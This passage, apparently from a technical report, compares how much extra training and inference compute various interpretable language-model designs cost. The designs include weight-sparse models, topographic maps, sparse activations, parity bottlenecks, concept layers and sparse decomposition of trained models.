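Sparse training could become more efficient. The gradual move from dense to sparse takes up at least half of training, but Gao and colleagues found that much faster schedules reached a similar final loss. A regular pattern of zeros, with two in every group of four weights, lets current chips run up to twice as fast, although the gain in practice was smaller. The researchers still expect that sparse models will always be less efficient than dense ones, because even a chip designed for them would need extra wiring to carry each weight to the right place, which leaves less room for arithmetic.

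Keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights would remain difficult even with more compute. Widening a model without adding nonzero weights helps, but current training methods also process the zeros, so each added zero adds to the compute required.

### What brain-like maps cost

Rathi and colleagues trained TopoLM and an ordinary model on the same data with the same settings, and stopped each one after its validation loss had risen three times in a row. TopoLM's final loss was 3.075, and the ordinary model's was 2.966. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so TopoLM's perplexity was about 21.65, which is 11.5% higher than the ordinary model's 19.41.

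TopoLM's loss is 3.7% higher than the ordinary model's. In ordinary models trained by Madsen and colleagues, loss fell in proportion to compute^−0.060. Under that scaling law, closing TopoLM's gap would take about 1.8 times the compute. The two studies used different data, so the true figure could be quite different.

Rathi and colleagues describe the drop in performance as close to nothing, partly because results on other tests were mixed. TopoLM scored lower on a test of grammar (0.71 against 0.76) but higher on a set of language tasks after fine-tuning (0.68 against 0.65). Because the comparison uses only one model of each kind, chance may explain some of these differences. An 11.5% rise in perplexity would probably still matter to a developer who spends money on every small reduction in loss.

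TopoNets seem to lose less performance. Deb and colleagues report that their language models matched or nearly matched the ordinary ones on the same grammar test, though a grammar test can miss losses that would show up in perplexity. They also report a "performance overhead" of 1–2% in preliminary tests, probably meaning training time. Their penalty covers less of the model than TopoLM's does.

Deb and colleagues expect a trade-off when the penalty is too strong, because a rigid map limits what the model can learn. Their image classifiers show one, with accuracy 25% below the baseline at the strongest setting. However, shrinking the mapped layers after training cut one language model by 19%, from 125.6 to 102.3 million parameters, so the smaller size might offset some of the penalty's drawbacks when the model is in use.

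### How much width sparse activations need

Korznikov and colleagues measured the trade-off between width and sparsity in 35 small models. They varied the width M, which is the number of neurons in each MLP block divided by 256, and the number K of neurons that can be active for each token. The loss approximately followed

loss = 1.696 × M^−0.038 × K^−0.015.

Reducing the number of active neurons from 64 to 8 multiplies the loss by 8^0.015 ≈ 1.032, a 3.2% increase. The width has to grow by a factor of 8^(0.015/0.038) ≈ 2.3 to cancel this increase. The ends of the exponents' 95% confidence intervals give factors between about 1.9 and 3.0.

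The formula is also not very precise for differences this small. For the team's main model, with M = 32 and K = 8, it gives a loss of 1.44, but the measured loss was 1.466. That error is more than half the effect of going from 64 active neurons to 8.

A direct comparison shows a larger overhead. The main model needed 8,192 neurons per block to match the loss of a dense model with 1,024. Keeping only eight neurons active saves only some of the computation, because the model has to calculate all 8,192 activations before it can select the largest eight. By a simple count, each block then needs about four times as many multiplications as the dense one, even if the computer skips the inactive neurons in the second half of the calculation.

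Korznikov and colleagues point out that mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many separate sub-networks, already have 8 to 64 times the usual width without a matching rise in compute. They suggest that very sparse models might not have to be worse at predicting text, which is plausible, but their experiment did not test it. The models were also very small, and they shared one random seed, so the confidence intervals do not cover variation between seeds. Width also has diminishing returns. At M = 64 and K = 8, 22.9% of the neurons were dead, even though the team reset inactive neurons every 1,000 steps.

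### Parity bottlenecks

A sparse bottleneck rewrites the input to an MLP block as a combination of a few features from a very large dictionary. The block receives only that combination, so an auditor can see all the information that reaches it. The dictionary can be learned during training, but this takes a lot of memory. In the largest design that Mack and colleagues considered, learned dictionaries would increase a model's size from 1.3 billion to 14.2 billion parameters.

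Mack and colleagues avoid storing a dictionary by calculating each feature's direction from its number. The number is written in binary, and each coordinate of the direction depends on whether certain bits contain an odd or even number of ones (their *parity*). Suppose that features have three-bit numbers and that the four coordinates check the first bit, the second bit, the third bit, and the second and third bits together. An odd count gives −1 and an even count gives 1:

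| Feature | Binary | Ones counted in each check | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 101 | 1, 0, 1, 1 | (−1, 1, −1, −1) |
| 6 | 110 | 1, 1, 0, 1 | (−1, −1, 1, −1) |

Multiplying the matching coordinates and adding the results gives 1 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 0, so the two directions are at right angles and do not interfere. With 1,024 coordinates, the real construction can produce about a million directions, with a cosine of at most about 0.06 between any two. The chip can calculate a direction faster than it could fetch one from memory.

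Comparing the input with every feature would still be slow, so the features form a hierarchy of two or three levels. The model scores the top-level features, keeps the best matches, and scores only the features below those. In early experiments, up to 90% of the features died. The team solved this by judging each feature's score relative to its own running average and spread, so that rarely used features can still be selected.

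Mack and colleagues trained these models on 20 billion tokens and compared them with dense models of the same architecture that reached nearly the same loss on far fewer tokens. The last column below multiplies the two kinds of overhead:

| Model | Tokens needed, relative to dense | Time per token with parity bottleneck | Time per token with learned dictionary | Total training time with parity bottleneck |
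|---|---|---|---|---|
| 205 million parameters, two levels | 9.4 times | 1.5 times | 4.6 times | About 14 times |
| 205 million parameters, three levels | 9.4 times | 2.1 times | 16.4 times | About 19 times |
| 1.3 billion parameters, two levels | 6.7 times | 1.2 times | 3.2 times | About 8 times |

They give the total as 8–14 times for models with 1.3 billion parameters. But this multiplication gives 14 times for a smaller model and more than 14 times for the three-level version.

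The comparison probably makes the bottleneck look more efficient than it is. The larger dense model was trained on only 3 billion tokens, little more than two per parameter, which is far fewer than developers normally use. A smaller dense model trained on more text could probably have reached the same loss with less compute. It is also unclear whether the ratio would hold for models trained to a much lower loss.

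In return, changing an answer on three standard tasks took fewer edits with the bottleneck's features than with those of a sparse autoencoder trained on the dense model. But the bottleneck's features scored lower on automated descriptions, at 0.80 compared with 0.86 and 0.89 for two kinds of autoencoder. The design also leaves attention unconstrained, because bottlenecks there made the models less interpretable.

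Parity bottlenecks partly provide canonical coordinates, since every model of the same width can use the same dictionary. But what each feature represents still depends on training, so feature 4,000 could respond to French text in one model and to legal language in another.

### Labelled concepts before the output

Madsen and colleagues, at the company Guide Labs, constrain only the last step of the computation. Their concept layer splits the transformer's final activations into labelled concepts, unlabelled concepts that the model learns itself, and a remainder. The output is a linear function of the sum of these parts, so each part's contribution can be calculated exactly. If labelled concepts add 3 to a word's score, unlabelled concepts add 1.5 and the remainder adds 0.5, the total score is 5.

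The labels come from a separate system that assigned more than 33,000 concepts to passages of the training text. It ran a 0.6-billion-parameter model over the whole training set, which by a rough calculation added 2% to the compute for the final model. The concept layer's share of the parameters falls with scale, from about 89% in a model with 10 million parameters to 4% in one with 8 billion.

Madsen and colleagues trained small models with and without the concept layer, across a wide range of compute, to measure its effect on capability. For ordinary next-word predictors, ten times as much compute lowered the loss by about 13% without the layer and 15% with it. They conclude that interpretability raises the loss by a small amount that stays fixed as scale increases.

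The evidence for a small offset is weaker than this suggests. The team acknowledges that the concept layer makes up most of the smallest models, which raises their loss and makes the improvement at larger sizes look steeper. The fitted curves also imply that the lowest achievable loss is 1.19 with the layer and 1.86 without it. It is hard to see why a bottleneck would lower the loss that much, so the curves are probably unreliable far beyond the data.

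The team's largest model, Steerling-8B, is an 8-billion-parameter *diffusion* language model, which fills in masked words in blocks instead of predicting one word at a time. Its loss was 2.72, while the curve fitted to small models predicted 2.61. That gap is as large as the difference between TopoLM and its baseline, so the curve could not be used to detect an increase in loss of that size.

Steerling-8B's average benchmark score is within about 10% of the scores of open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute. A model with a concept layer can therefore be useful, but the comparison does not isolate the layer's effect on performance, because the other models also differ in their training data and in how they generate text.

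Training ties each concept to its label, so the same concept has the same position in every model trained with the same list. None of the penalties gives auditors this advantage. As with gradient routing, however, the developer has to think of each concept in advance. The concept layer also shows only which concepts affect the output. The transformer before it can compute them in any heads and layers, so an auditor might learn that "danger" contributed to a refusal without learning how the model decided that the request was dangerous.

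By the team's measure, about 12% of the influence on Steerling-8B's outputs passes through the remainder instead of the concepts. The team tested a smaller model without a remainder, but it lost too much capability. Sending all influence through the concepts therefore reduces capability more than the small offset suggests, and someone would still have to interpret the unlabelled concepts.

### Making a finished model sparse

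Sparse weight decomposition starts from a trained dense model, so it doesn't require pretraining a new one. Yan and colleagues replace a weight matrix W with the product of two sparse matrices, A and B. Each new unit between A and B takes input from a few coordinates and adds its result to a few others. If part of W adds up ten inputs and sends the sum to ten outputs, it uses 100 weights, but a single new unit can do the same with ten weights in A and ten in B.

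The method looks for the A and B that minimise the average of ‖hW − hAB‖², where h is an activation from a sample of text, while limiting the number of nonzero weights. It adjusts A with B fixed, then B with A fixed, and repeats. Using a sample focuses the limited number of weights on approximating W for inputs that the model actually receives. A version that needs no text treats all directions of h as equally important.

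Yan and colleagues compared the method with transcoders and with Bushnaq and colleagues' approach, which splits weights into simple parts. At the same accuracy, the method needed less than 1% of the training data that these tools need. Its circuits also reached the same levels of sufficiency and necessity with fewer connections, although counting connections favours a method that makes them sparse.

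Researchers have replaced single matrices in models with up to 27 billion parameters. Replacing all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 small was harder because small errors added up, and they had to fine-tune the nonzero weights to correct for them. Nobody has shown that a complete replacement works for a large model.

Only the auditor uses the sparse copy, so the deployed model stays as capable and fast as before. But the method doesn't change where the model's computations happen, so it cannot give two models the same layout, though it can make one model easier to examine. The copy may also differ from the original on rare prompts, which hardly affect the average error.

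### Paying for every model or only once

A penalty that acts throughout training adds the most compute when a developer applies it to every deployed model. Steerling-8B took about 161,000 A100 GPU-hours to pretrain. If the estimate for weight-sparse models holds at that scale, an equally capable weight-sparse model would take 16 million to 161 million GPU-hours, and every answer would also take 100 to 1,000 times as much compute.

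Extra compute in use can matter more than extra compute in training. Parity bottlenecks mainly increase the amount of training text, which affects compute only during training. Suppose the larger model is 1.2 times slower in use, as it was in training, and a dense model would need equal compute for training and use. Total compute then rises by a factor of (8.2 + 1.2) ÷ 2 = 4.7. If the dense model would instead need nine times as much compute for use as for training, the factor falls to (8.2 + 9 × 1.2) ÷ 10 = 1.9. A developer might accept this near-doubling for a model with an unusually sensitive job.

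Gao and colleagues propose training a single series of weight-sparse research models, up to about the ability of GPT-3, to find out which kinds of circuit to look for in other models. Many auditors could then share the compute spent on one model. Bridged sparse models, by contrast, would have to be trained separately for each deployed model, but training them only on a narrow task would limit the compute needed.

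These uses take less compute, but they depend on the dense model also having the sparse model's mechanisms. Sheng and Fu's results give reason to doubt that it does when the two are trained separately. Failures that a sparse model suggests, such as the one on long nested lists, are still worth checking in the deployed model, because the tests need only black-box access and almost no compute.
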